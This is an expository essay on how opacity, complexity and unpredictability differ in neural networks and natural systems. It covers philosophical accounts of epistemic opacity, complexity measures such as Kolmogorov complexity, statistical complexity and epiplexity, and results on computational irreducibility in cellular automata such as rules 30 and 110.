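# Computational opacity and genuine complexity in neural networks and natural systems

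## What opacity, complexity and unpredictability mean

People often call neural networks opaque, complex and unpredictable. These networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current artificial intelligence. A process is opaque to someone who cannot know or understand the steps that matter in it, or why those steps produce their result. A complex system has many interacting parts that organise themselves into structure, as cells do in a brain or species in an ecosystem. A system is unpredictable when people cannot foresee what it will do.

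Discussions of AI often treat opacity, complexity and unpredictability as the same thing. When a chatbot gives an answer that nobody expected, people take it as evidence that nobody understands the system, or that it has become complex in the way living things are. Unpredictability could be good evidence of opacity or complexity without being the same as either, but judging this requires defining each term independently of the others.

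### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results become the input to the next layer.

For example, a very small network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Two units in a middle layer are enough. The first adds the inputs. The second adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it is above zero only when both inputs are 1. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. For inputs 1 and 0 that gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for inputs 1 and 1 it gives 2 − 2 = 0. Nine numbers define this network, and a reader can hold them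 all in mind along with the reason they work.

In larger networks nobody picks the numbers by hand. Training begins with random weights and a large stock of examples. A loss function, L, measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

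w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The procedure repeats over many batches of examples. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes the goal as automating the search for a function that approximates whatever generated the data. People choose the architecture, the data and the loss, and the procedure sets the weights.

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

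pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The most probable token rises to 87 per cent at T = 0.5 and falls to 51 per cent at T = 2. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100 per cent, so "temperature zero" means always choosing the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

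### Opacity

Most of the later philosophical debate starts from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process, that is, one that matters for knowing or justifying the result. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all such elements. Ordinary opacity can end because it depends on what San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the agent's state of knowledge. The same process can be opaque to a student in October and clear to her in June. For a human being, no feasible effort could remove essential opacity.

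Humphreys thought most computational science was essentially opaque, because no human can examine and justify every step of a large simulation. The word "essentially" may be too strong, since Humphreys also granted that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to a model that now needs a computer. According to Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021), the philosopher Julian Newman has also suggested that better-constructed software could avoid the opacity of simulations altogether.

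Neural networks are a harder case for the definition. Duede observes that they are fully transparent in a mathematical sense. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, though there may be billions, and can compute every operation. But the reader generally cannot say what the weights mean in terms of the network's subject matter, or how the parts combine to give the output.

Humphreys cited both speed and intricacy as obstacles to inspection, but Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is irrelevant. A computer does even a trivial sum too fast to watch, yet anyone can check it afterwards from a log. Size is a real obstacle, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. But even with a modest image classifier, a patient person could follow each unit as it responded to a new picture, arrive at the correct label, and still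 not know why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed. The nine-number network can be understood because it has a short explanation: it counts the inputs, then cancels the case where both are on. A complete trace of a large network does not provide such an explanation.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, retains time in the definition of opacity because a responsible person has to survey the steps of a computation soon enough to make a decision. By that standard, current language models are opaque to both users and engineers. Schliesser also doubts that inspecting the steps afterward would always succeed.

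Some of the difficulty comes from the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", which Beisbart shows leads to a dilemma. If one divides a simulation into large pieces, a scientist can know something about all of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If one divides it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Beisbart therefore abandons the phrase and calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This fits neural networks better, because a person who asks why a model rejected a loan application wants to understand the decision, not read a list of multiplications.

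#### Where opacity comes from

People can fail to understand a system for ordinary reasons. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of these reasons, which includes corporate or state secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale and complexity. Outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, because a company owns it. Its documentation indicates that it is simple enough to follow, so disclosure would remove the opacity. Publishing a language model's weights would also end the secrecy, but the model's scale would still make it hard to understand.

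A system can also be opaque at one level and clear at another. Creel separates knowledge of the algorithm (the general rules that turn input into output), of the structure (how the code carries out those rules) and of the run (what happened on particular hardware with particular data). Having one does not guarantee having another:

- Climate modellers add local patches that make a program work but have no basis in physics. After enough of them, nobody can state the algorithm of the whole.
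- Cosmologists discovered coding errors only when they computed the same function with two standard software packages and compared the results.
- Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, a fault that no amount of reading the code would reveal.

Neural networks add a complication because each involves two algorithms. Engineers wrote the training procedure and know it well, but nobody wrote the procedure that the trained weights carry out.

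Other philosophers draw the same distinction. Doboszewski and Elder report that Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. They report that Søgaard similarly distinguishes training-opacity, which concerns why the training data yielded these weights, from inference-opacity, which concerns why a given input yields a given output. Søgaard also evaluated five features of networks as possible causes of opacity: size, continuous values, nonlinear functions, internal variables with no assigned meaning, and training in successive small batches.

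One can test each suspected cause of opacity by adding it to a model that anybody can follow and seeing whether the model becomes hard to follow. Nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque, since a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is nonlinear but easy to follow, and so is an income tax with brackets. Size makes inference opaque, because nobody can follow a flowchart with a million nested questions. Training in batches causes training-opacity, because even in a network with two weights, the final values may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived. These conclusions rest on judgement about what people find easy, not on experiments, and they show that size is enough to cause opacity but do not rule out other causes.

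A system can be opaque because of its size alone, without being complex in the way a brain is. For example, a spam filter that added up separate evidence from a billion word patterns, each with its own weight, would be too big for anyone to understand, even though its parts would not interact at all.

#### The person or the process

All these accounts describe a relation between a process and somebody who tries to understand it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that an agent's limits cannot explain some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning, because it neither arises from those limits nor responds to changes in them. The disagreement is partly about causes. If no short account of some network existed, every inspector who looked for one would fail, however able. The network could still be called "opaque to everybody", which keeps the relation, but it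 would be odd to blame the inspectors. Beisbart offers a usable convention, in which unqualified opacity means opacity to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability. The two views will mostly lead to the same verdict on present language models, but they differ over whether more skilful people would help.

San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees and varies with the agent's purpose and abilities. Duede's example from knot theory illustrates the role of purpose. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it reached an accuracy of about 0.78, compared with 0.25 for guessing. They then measured how sensitive the loss was to each geometric quantity, found that three quantities carried most of the information, and used those three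 to form a conjecture. A mathematical proof of the conjecture does not depend on the network, so the network's opacity did no harm for this purpose, though it would be a problem for a doctor who had to justify a diagnosis.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a specific medical worry, that a network may sort scans into "cancer" and "no cancer" using non-medical information that somebody encoded in the images by mistake. Humphreys, in later work that Ratti discusses, traced such problems to "representational opacity". A network's representations are implicit and distributed over many numbers, so a person has to transform the numbers to find out what they refer to. Ratti accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that scientists lose control, because they still govern other parts of the work. A statement that a network is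 opaque is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom the network is opaque and for what purpose.

### Complexity

Much of the writing on opacity uses "complex" to mean big or intricate. Humphreys describes simulations as too fast and too complex for anyone to reproduce, and Burrell's classification puts scale and complexity under one heading. If "complex" means "too much to follow", complex processes are opaque by definition, and there is no connection between complexity and opacity left to investigate. Scientists who study complex systems use the word in a more specific sense.

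In *Science and Complexity* (1948), the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished three kinds of scientific problem. Some involve a few variables, such as the path of one billiard ball. Others involve vast numbers of parts that behave erratically one by one but average out, like the molecules of a gas, so statistical methods work well on them. Weaver called this disorganised complexity. The third kind falls between these two and involves a sizeable number of factors that interlock into an organic whole, such as what makes an evening primrose open when it does. Weaver called this organised complexity, and the modern idea of complexity descends from it.

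In *What Is a Complex System?* (2020), the philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner list the features of complex systems instead of giving a definition. Complex systems have many parts, disorder and diversity among those parts, feedback, and a flow of energy or matter that keeps them away from equilibrium. These conditions produce spontaneous order, nonlinearity, robustness under disturbance, nested and modular structure, memory of the past, and sometimes adaptive behaviour. Systems differ in which features they have. A brain has all of them, while a hurricane organises itself and persists but does not adapt. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition, and the formal measures that mathematicians have proposed capture different features on the list.

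Complexity does not always make a system harder to understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. Physicists describe such properties by coarse-graining, or replacing a detailed description with fewer, larger-scale variables that still predict behaviour. Emergence here means the appearance of larger-scale organisation that makes such a shorter description possible, so a surprising result alone does not count. Interactions among parts make a system harder to trace, but the order they produce may give people a shorter description they can understand.

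A language model has many parts, but how many other features of complexity it has depends on whether one examines the model in use or in training. Its weights normally stay fixed while it answers, whereas each training step feeds back into the next.

### Unpredictability

Whether someone can predict an output depends on what information and how much computing they have. In the three-token example above, a person who understood the network perfectly could state the odds at temperature 1 but not which token would come next, because the program draws it at random. At temperature zero, the same person could predict the token by running the weights on the prompt with the same software and hardware. A user with only the prompt might be surprised at either temperature, even though the network works the same way in all these cases.

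Prediction also fails for other reasons. The observer may lack information or computing power. The system may show sensitive dependence, as in chaos, where small differences in the starting state grow into large ones. Or the process may be computationally irreducible, so that nobody can find its outcome appreciably faster than by running it step by step. Opaque systems, however, are often easy to predict. Someone who doesn't know how an image classifier works can still confidently predict that it will label a clear photograph of a cat correctly.

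Four familiar systems show how the properties come apart.

| System | Opaque? | Complex system? | Unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | To most users, but not to its engineers | No: many parts, but no self-organisation | Yes for a long multiplication, to a person without pen and paper; no to anyone with a second calculator |
| Modern cipher with a published design | Not to a cryptographer, who knows each step and its purpose | No | Yes to anyone without the key, using any feasible computation; no to the holder of the key |
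| Simulated flock following known rules | Partly: the rules are clear, a particular turn may not be | Yes | Often in its detailed path, to anyone who has not run it; much less in its general form |
| Human brain | Yes, to everyone at present | Yes | Often in detail, to other people; much less in habits and routine |

A cipher's output is pseudorandom, meaning that a short deterministic program produces it but no feasible computation can distinguish it from random noise. The cipher is the clearest example of a system that lacks the opacity and complexity of a brain but is far harder for an outsider to predict.

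Whether the simulated flock is opaque is open to dispute. Each bird avoids getting too close to its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them. Humphreys holds that in simulations of this type, which build large-scale behaviour out of many simple agents, the details between the rules and the outcome are inaccessible to human scientists. That is right if the aim is to account for every movement, but the rules are enough to explain why the birds bunch together at all.

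### When one property is a sign of another

Despite these cases, surprise may still be a useful sign of opacity or complexity, because a useful sign can have exceptions and four chosen examples cannot show how common the exceptions are. A reliable sign of a property is common where the property is present and rare where it is absent, but people tend to check only whether it is common where the property is present.

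How strongly a surprising output suggests that a system is opaque depends on how often well-understood systems also surprise their users. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 opaque systems sometimes produce outputs that their users fail to foresee. If 80 of every 100 well-understood systems do the same, an observer who began at even odds that a system is opaque should move only from 50 to about 53 per cent on seeing a surprise. If just 10 of them do, the observer should move to 90 per cent.

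For generative models, researchers can make two such comparisons. They can compare how often unpredictable outputs come from opaque systems and from systems that somebody understands, and how often they come from complex systems and from simple ones. The observer has to have the same information and computing power on both sides. Comparing a chatbot's user, who sees only the prompt, with a cryptographer who holds the key would measure a difference between two people. Researchers also need some way other than surprise to establish which systems are opaque or complex, or they will be assuming the link they are trying to test.

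## Mathematical measures that separate disorder from structure

Since the 1960s, mathematicians and physicists have proposed several measures of complexity that do not depend on how surprised an observer is. Most apply to a string of symbols, such as a record of coin tosses, a genome or text from a language model.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

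K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but they also have low complexity because a short program can compute them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no short program. To print them, a programmer would have to write the tosses into the code, which takes about a million bits.

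Random noise ranks at the top of the scale because nearly every string is close to incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs of n − c bits or fewer, given the usual rule that no program may be the beginning of another. Each program prints at most one string, so at most one string in 2ᶜ has a program at least c bits shorter than itself. With c = 10, that is one string in 1,024.

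This makes Kolmogorov complexity a measure of disorder. In *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, Zurek (1989) uses it as a counterpart of entropy for a single microscopic state of a physical system. In *Measuring Complexity*, Szabo (1994) points out that a hot gas and the DNA of a California condor both take many bits to describe. But biologists who call the condor complex mean something that a hot gas lacks. Shuffling the letters of the condor's genome would even, almost certainly, raise its Kolmogorov complexity, because it would remove repeats that a short program could exploit, although the shuffled genome could no longer produce a bird.

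### Logical depth and effective complexity

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring time instead of length. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, among programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance s matters when the shortest program is very slow but another of nearly the same length is fast. Coin tosses are shallow because their program only copies them out, and a million zeros are shallow because a simple loop prints them quickly. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to run. For example, a short program can list who wins each of a million chess positions under perfect play, using the rules and an exhaustive search. As far as anyone knows, every program of about that length would take an astronomically long time.

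Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, describes deep objects as "containing internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history", a description that fits organisms well. Bennett also rejected defining a system as complex if it can carry out any computation that a digital computer can. That criterion concerns what a system could do, not its current state, so a computer with an empty memory that had never run a program would count as complex.

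*Effective Complexity* (Gell-Mann and Lloyd, 2004) still uses description length as the measure, but applies it only to an object's regularities. The method is to find a set of strings of which the given string is a typical member, then compress the description of the set. For a million coin tosses, the set is "all strings of a million bits, each equally likely", which takes one line to describe. Marcolli's *Notions of Complexity and Information* accordingly gives a completely random sequence maximal Kolmogorov complexity and zero effective complexity. A million zeros also have an effective complexity close to zero. A novel would have a higher effective complexity than either, because a description of the set of texts like it would have to cover vocabulary, grammar and a good deal about people. The novelist's particular choices within those constraints would count as random.

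In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) made the definition of effective complexity precise. They proved that incompressible strings are effectively simple and that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length. They also showed that a string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large logical depth, Bennett's measure, while below the threshold the depth can be arbitrarily small. The two measures start from different ideas, so their agreement about the most structured strings is somewhat reassuring.

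### Entropy rate and statistical complexity

Logical depth and effective complexity are hard to calculate except in extreme cases, but statistical complexity can be calculated by hand for simple sequences. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced it in 1989 for processes that emit one symbol after another. An observer can predict the next symbols as well as possible without remembering the whole past, because many different pasts lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. Pasts that lead to the same probabilities form a group called a causal state. *Software in the natural world* (2024) describes this grouping as a coarse-graining of the past.

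Let πᵢ be the long-run fraction of the time that the process spends in causal state i, and hᵢ the uncertainty in bits about the next symbol from that state. Then:

entropy rate = Σᵢ πᵢ hᵢ

statistical complexity = − Σᵢ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all earlier ones. Statistical complexity is the information about the past that an observer has to store to predict accurately. Crutchfield's *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) distinguishes them as the information a process produces and the information it stores. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (2001) that causal states are the smallest representation that predicts accurately, so the observer cannot store less without losing accuracy.

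A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability ½ each, whatever the earlier tosses were. All pasts therefore belong to a single causal state, which has probability π = 1. The entropy rate is 1 bit per toss. The statistical complexity is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0, because past tosses don't help predict future ones.

To predict the strict alternation 010101…, an observer has to know whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. These two possibilities correspond to two causal states, and the process spends half its time in each. From either state the next symbol is certain, so the entropy rate is 0. The statistical complexity is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. An observer who starts watching partway through needs to see one symbol before she can predict the rest. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls her state before that symbol a transient state, which never recurs and so has a long-run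 probability of zero.

The "golden mean" process mixes chance with a rule. Two zeros never occur in a row, and otherwise 0 and 1 are equally likely. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are again two causal states:

- State A: the last symbol was 1. The next is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, so h = 1 bit.
- State B: the last symbol was 0. The next must be 1, so h = 0.

The process enters B only from A, and does so on half its visits to A, so π_B = ½ π_A. The two fractions add up to 1, which gives π_A = 2/3 and π_B = 1/3. Hence:

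entropy rate = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit

statistical complexity = −2/3 log₂ 2/3 − 1/3 log₂ 1/3 ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bit

The table adds two further cases, a biased coin and a long repeating pattern.

| Sequence | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| Coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time | about 0.5 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 2/3 | about 0.918 |
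| Strict alternation | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern that repeats only every 1,024 symbols | 0 | 10 |

Unpredictability, measured by the entropy rate, and structure, measured by the statistical complexity, are separate quantities. A coin's entropy rate can be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit per toss, depending on its bias, but its statistical complexity is always 0. Lengthening a repeating pattern raises its statistical complexity without limit while its entropy rate stays at 0. The entropy rate alone therefore does not determine the amount of structure, except at its maximum. A sequence of zeros and ones with an entropy rate of exactly 1 bit per symbol must be a series of fair coin tosses, which has no structure. Maximal unpredictability is thus evidence against structure, at least for an observer with unlimited computing power.

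### Pseudorandom generators

Real observers have limited computing power, and a pseudorandom generator shows how much this matters. The generator uses fixed rules to expand a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one, for example from 128 bits to a million. The output has a short description, consisting of the seed and the generator's code, which is perhaps a few thousand bits long. But to anyone who lacks the seed and can do only a feasible amount of computing, the output looks like a million coin tosses.

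The construction can be very plain. JAX, a programming library for machine learning, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Cryptographers define success by a test. Let D be any program with a feasible running time that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0, according to whether the string passes as random. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every such D, the difference

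| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |

is negligible, where s is a random seed and u is a truly random string as long as the output. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of the seed's length. The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction: no feasible program can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than a coin toss would.

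An observer could in principle try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but a machine that tested a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists. The security of such generators rests on the standard assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

If someone has the output but not the seed and wants to know why the 700,000th bit is a 1, the process is opaque to her for that purpose. On the standard assumption, no feasible effort would change this. As with the cipher, she may know the published design and lack only the 128-bit seed. Yet the process has almost no complexity. The program is short, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is low. The program also runs quickly, so the output is shallow, and nothing in the process organises itself.

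### Epiplexity

The older measures misdescribe this case because they assume unlimited computing. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty, counts at most 128 bits in the generator's output, since that is all the chance that went in. Finzi and colleagues therefore define a pair of measures for an observer with a fixed computing budget. Let P be a program that assigns a probability to any possible dataset and runs within a time limit T. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimises

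|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

where X is the data and E is the average over the data that might occur. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), a contraction of "epistemic complexity". The remaining term, E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

The formula describes someone who sends data to a colleague in two parts, a model and then whatever the model fails to predict. A longer model is worth sending only if it saves more bits than it costs. For coin tosses the best model is a one-line statement that all strings are equally likely, so epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is the whole length. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output gets the same verdict. For n bits of output from a seed of k bits, where ε is the negligible advantage that any feasible test can gain and c is a constant:

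H > n − 2 − nε(k) and S ≤ c + nε(k)

Simply adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity would not have achieved this, because the generator's own program is fast as well as short.

#### Estimating it

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the training puts into the weights. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, summed over all training steps. This area is large when the loss declines slowly over a long period, and small when the loss never falls, as on noise, or falls almost at once, as on a trivial pattern.

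This estimate is not a proven bound. A more rigorous method, called requential coding, trains one network on text or other data that a second network generates, and adds up the bits needed to convey those training examples. Finzi and colleagues found that it was 2 to 10 times slower than the estimate and usually gave values several times lower, but the two methods ranked most datasets similarly. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that one common set-up needs about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training and twice the memory.

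#### Experiments

The clearest experiment used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. An eight-bit table specifies each rule, so there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the final row from the starting row.

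| Rule | Random information | Structural information | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Loss quickly reached its minimum |
| 30 | High | Low | No progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | Loss kept falling with more computing |

All three rules are equally short and ran for the same length of time. The networks had the least to learn from the outputs of rule 30, which they could not predict at all, and rule 15, which they predicted easily.

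Another experiment shows how much the result depends on the observer's computing budget. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out the history in 16 stages. At small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because the networks learned more of the automaton's moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the stage-by-stage network gave the shorter description and the epiplexity fell abruptly, presumably because a brief simulation of the rule had replaced the learned patterns. The same data therefore had less structure for an observer with enough computing power to use the simulation. If a process is computationally irreducible, learned patterns could not fully replace simulating it.

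The order of the data also affects these measures. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. Working out the moves from the board is harder, and at larger compute budgets the board-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the board-first network matched the other on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

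For natural data, they compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with five billion tokens of each and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because over 99 per cent of their information was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Text had the most epiplexity, though this was still a tiny fraction of its total information.

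Unpredictability and structure can also occur together. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system, and asked it to predict the state after a time long enough for a tiny initial difference to grow about ten-trillion-fold. Telling the model the starting state, to limited precision, hardly improved its predictions. The model still learned which states the system visits and how often, a distribution shaped like a butterfly. Failed forecasts alone therefore don't show whether a system has hidden structure, since they also occur with rule 30, which has none.

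#### Follow-ups and objections

Later work mostly tests whether epiplexity identifies useful training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports on models with 124 million weights, each trained on one of five sources such as Wikipedia or GitHub. Sources with higher epiplexity gave better average results on seven other tasks, but the correlation of 0.88 is suggestive at best, since it rests on five data points and has a p-value of 0.05. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) found that models trained first on synthetic data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better later (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error). The final loss on the synthetic data, which reflects its unpredictability, was almost unrelated to later performance (−0.08). But epiplexity ranked similar data-generating programs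 poorly. In two of three automated searches for good programs, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one but led to worse predictions.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity counts structure even when it is irrelevant to a given task. Their theory is also weaker than the experiments might suggest. Again assuming one-way functions exist, they prove that data with growing epiplexity exist, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic in the length of the data, and the proof does not identify an example. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) argues that epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle and ignores the resources a learner uses along the way, which is more a limit on scope than an error. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) argues that neither estimation method gives a signal that can be computed efficiently enough for engineers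 to train a network to increase epiplexity directly.

### Limits of the measures

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. But this program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, so the string it printed would have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

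Gregory Chaitin proved the stronger result that any consistent formal system of proof has a limit L such that nobody can use the system to prove that a particular string has a complexity above L, although nearly all long strings do. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. They add that the same barrier applies to sophistication, a close relative of effective complexity, so nobody can prove that a specific string has a great deal of structure in this sense.

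People can prove that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the string is complex. An ordinary file compressor would not shorten a million pseudorandom bits, even though a description of a few thousand bits exists. Shalizi, in his online survey *Complexity Measures*, jokes that authors bring out Kolmogorov complexity to pay homage to it before it is "solemnly put away as useless for any practical application".

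Statistical complexity is easy to calculate when the process is known, as in the worked sequences. When researchers have only a record of the output, they must estimate the causal states from it, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that there is no general-purpose way to do so. Estimation is especially hard for a language model because its next-token probabilities can depend on thousands of earlier tokens and almost no long passage recurs.

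All the values also depend on how the data are described. Changing the programming language shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the same for every string, but for a short string that constant may be larger than the complexity itself. An observer who recorded only every second symbol of the strict alternation would see a constant sequence and get a statistical complexity of 0 instead of 1. Wikipedia's *Effective complexity* reports critics' objection that the measure depends on subjective decisions about which information to discount as random. Epiplexity depends on the observer by design. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of simulated market crises. A network may learn a lot from them if it sees only the price paths, but their epiplexity can collapse once the learner also has the simulator's code.

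Two reasonable measures can give different values for the same process. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026), which applies these methods to flashes of radio waves from space, also describes excess entropy, a lower limit on the memory any model needs to generate a process. For the golden mean process, excess entropy is 0.918 − 0.667, or about 0.25 bit, roughly a quarter of the statistical complexity.

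In living things, biologists care about more than the length of a description. *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (2026) distinguishes an organism's total structural complexity from the part that measurably affects its fitness. That part varies with the environment. The genes that build a fish's eyes take the same number of bits to describe in a sunlit stream as in a dark cave, but they help the fish find food only in the stream.

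## What computational hardness proves about prediction and explanation

The networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on rule 30 made no progress in predicting it. Perhaps nobody can predict the rule without running it, or perhaps those networks missed a way to do so. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and hardware a problem requires, can sometimes settle such questions by proving that no fast method exists. The proofs usually assume a well-known conjecture.

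### Shortcuts in cellular automata

Rule 30 is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, and some of the others have shortcuts. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so a block of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. A block that starts w cells wide is w − 2t cells wide after t steps, so we can find its width by subtraction without running the automaton.

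Rule 90 has a less obvious shortcut. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, which amounts to adding the neighbours without carrying (1 ⊕ 1 = 0). Over two steps, the cell's own old value enters the sum twice and cancels, which leaves the sum of the cells two places away on either side. The same cancellation works for every power of two:

x(i, t + 2ᵏ) = x(i − 2ᵏ, t) ⊕ x(i + 2ᵏ, t)

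In rule 90, adding two cells of the present row gives a cell's value 1,024 steps ahead. Yet when the rule starts from a random row, its output still looks random.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computationally irreducible" for processes that have no appreciable shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, he writes that obviously simple behaviour, meaning repetitive or nested, is always reducible, and that practically all other behaviour is irreducible. He derives this from the broader idea that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, so no predictor can systematically outrun them. In *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*, he calls this broader idea a "bold hypothesis" and concedes that some aspect of it could turn out to be false.

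Irreducibility is unproved even for rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example. In 2019 he offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells below a single starting 1 (*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*). One is whether finding the nth cell of that column always takes at least about n operations. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates, so the answer could be yes even if a considerably faster method exists. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a personal website on these problems, listed all three as open in October 2026.

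The digits of π show that a computation can have a shortcut even when none is apparent. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s mathematicians assumed nobody could compute the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it, which nobody had foreseen from looking at the digits. The method still takes at least about n operations, so the saving is limited.

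### What is proved about Rule 110

The strongest theorem concerns Rule 110, under which a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had earlier proved that Rule 110 is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But his proof used a chain of imitations that was exponentially slow, partly because it stored numbers as tally marks. Rule 110 might have needed so many steps for any useful work that its universality was little evidence of how hard it is to predict over a reasonable time.

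*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) removed the exponential slowdown. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) estimates that Rule 110 can imitate t steps of a Turing machine in a number of steps that grows no faster than t³ log t. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete.

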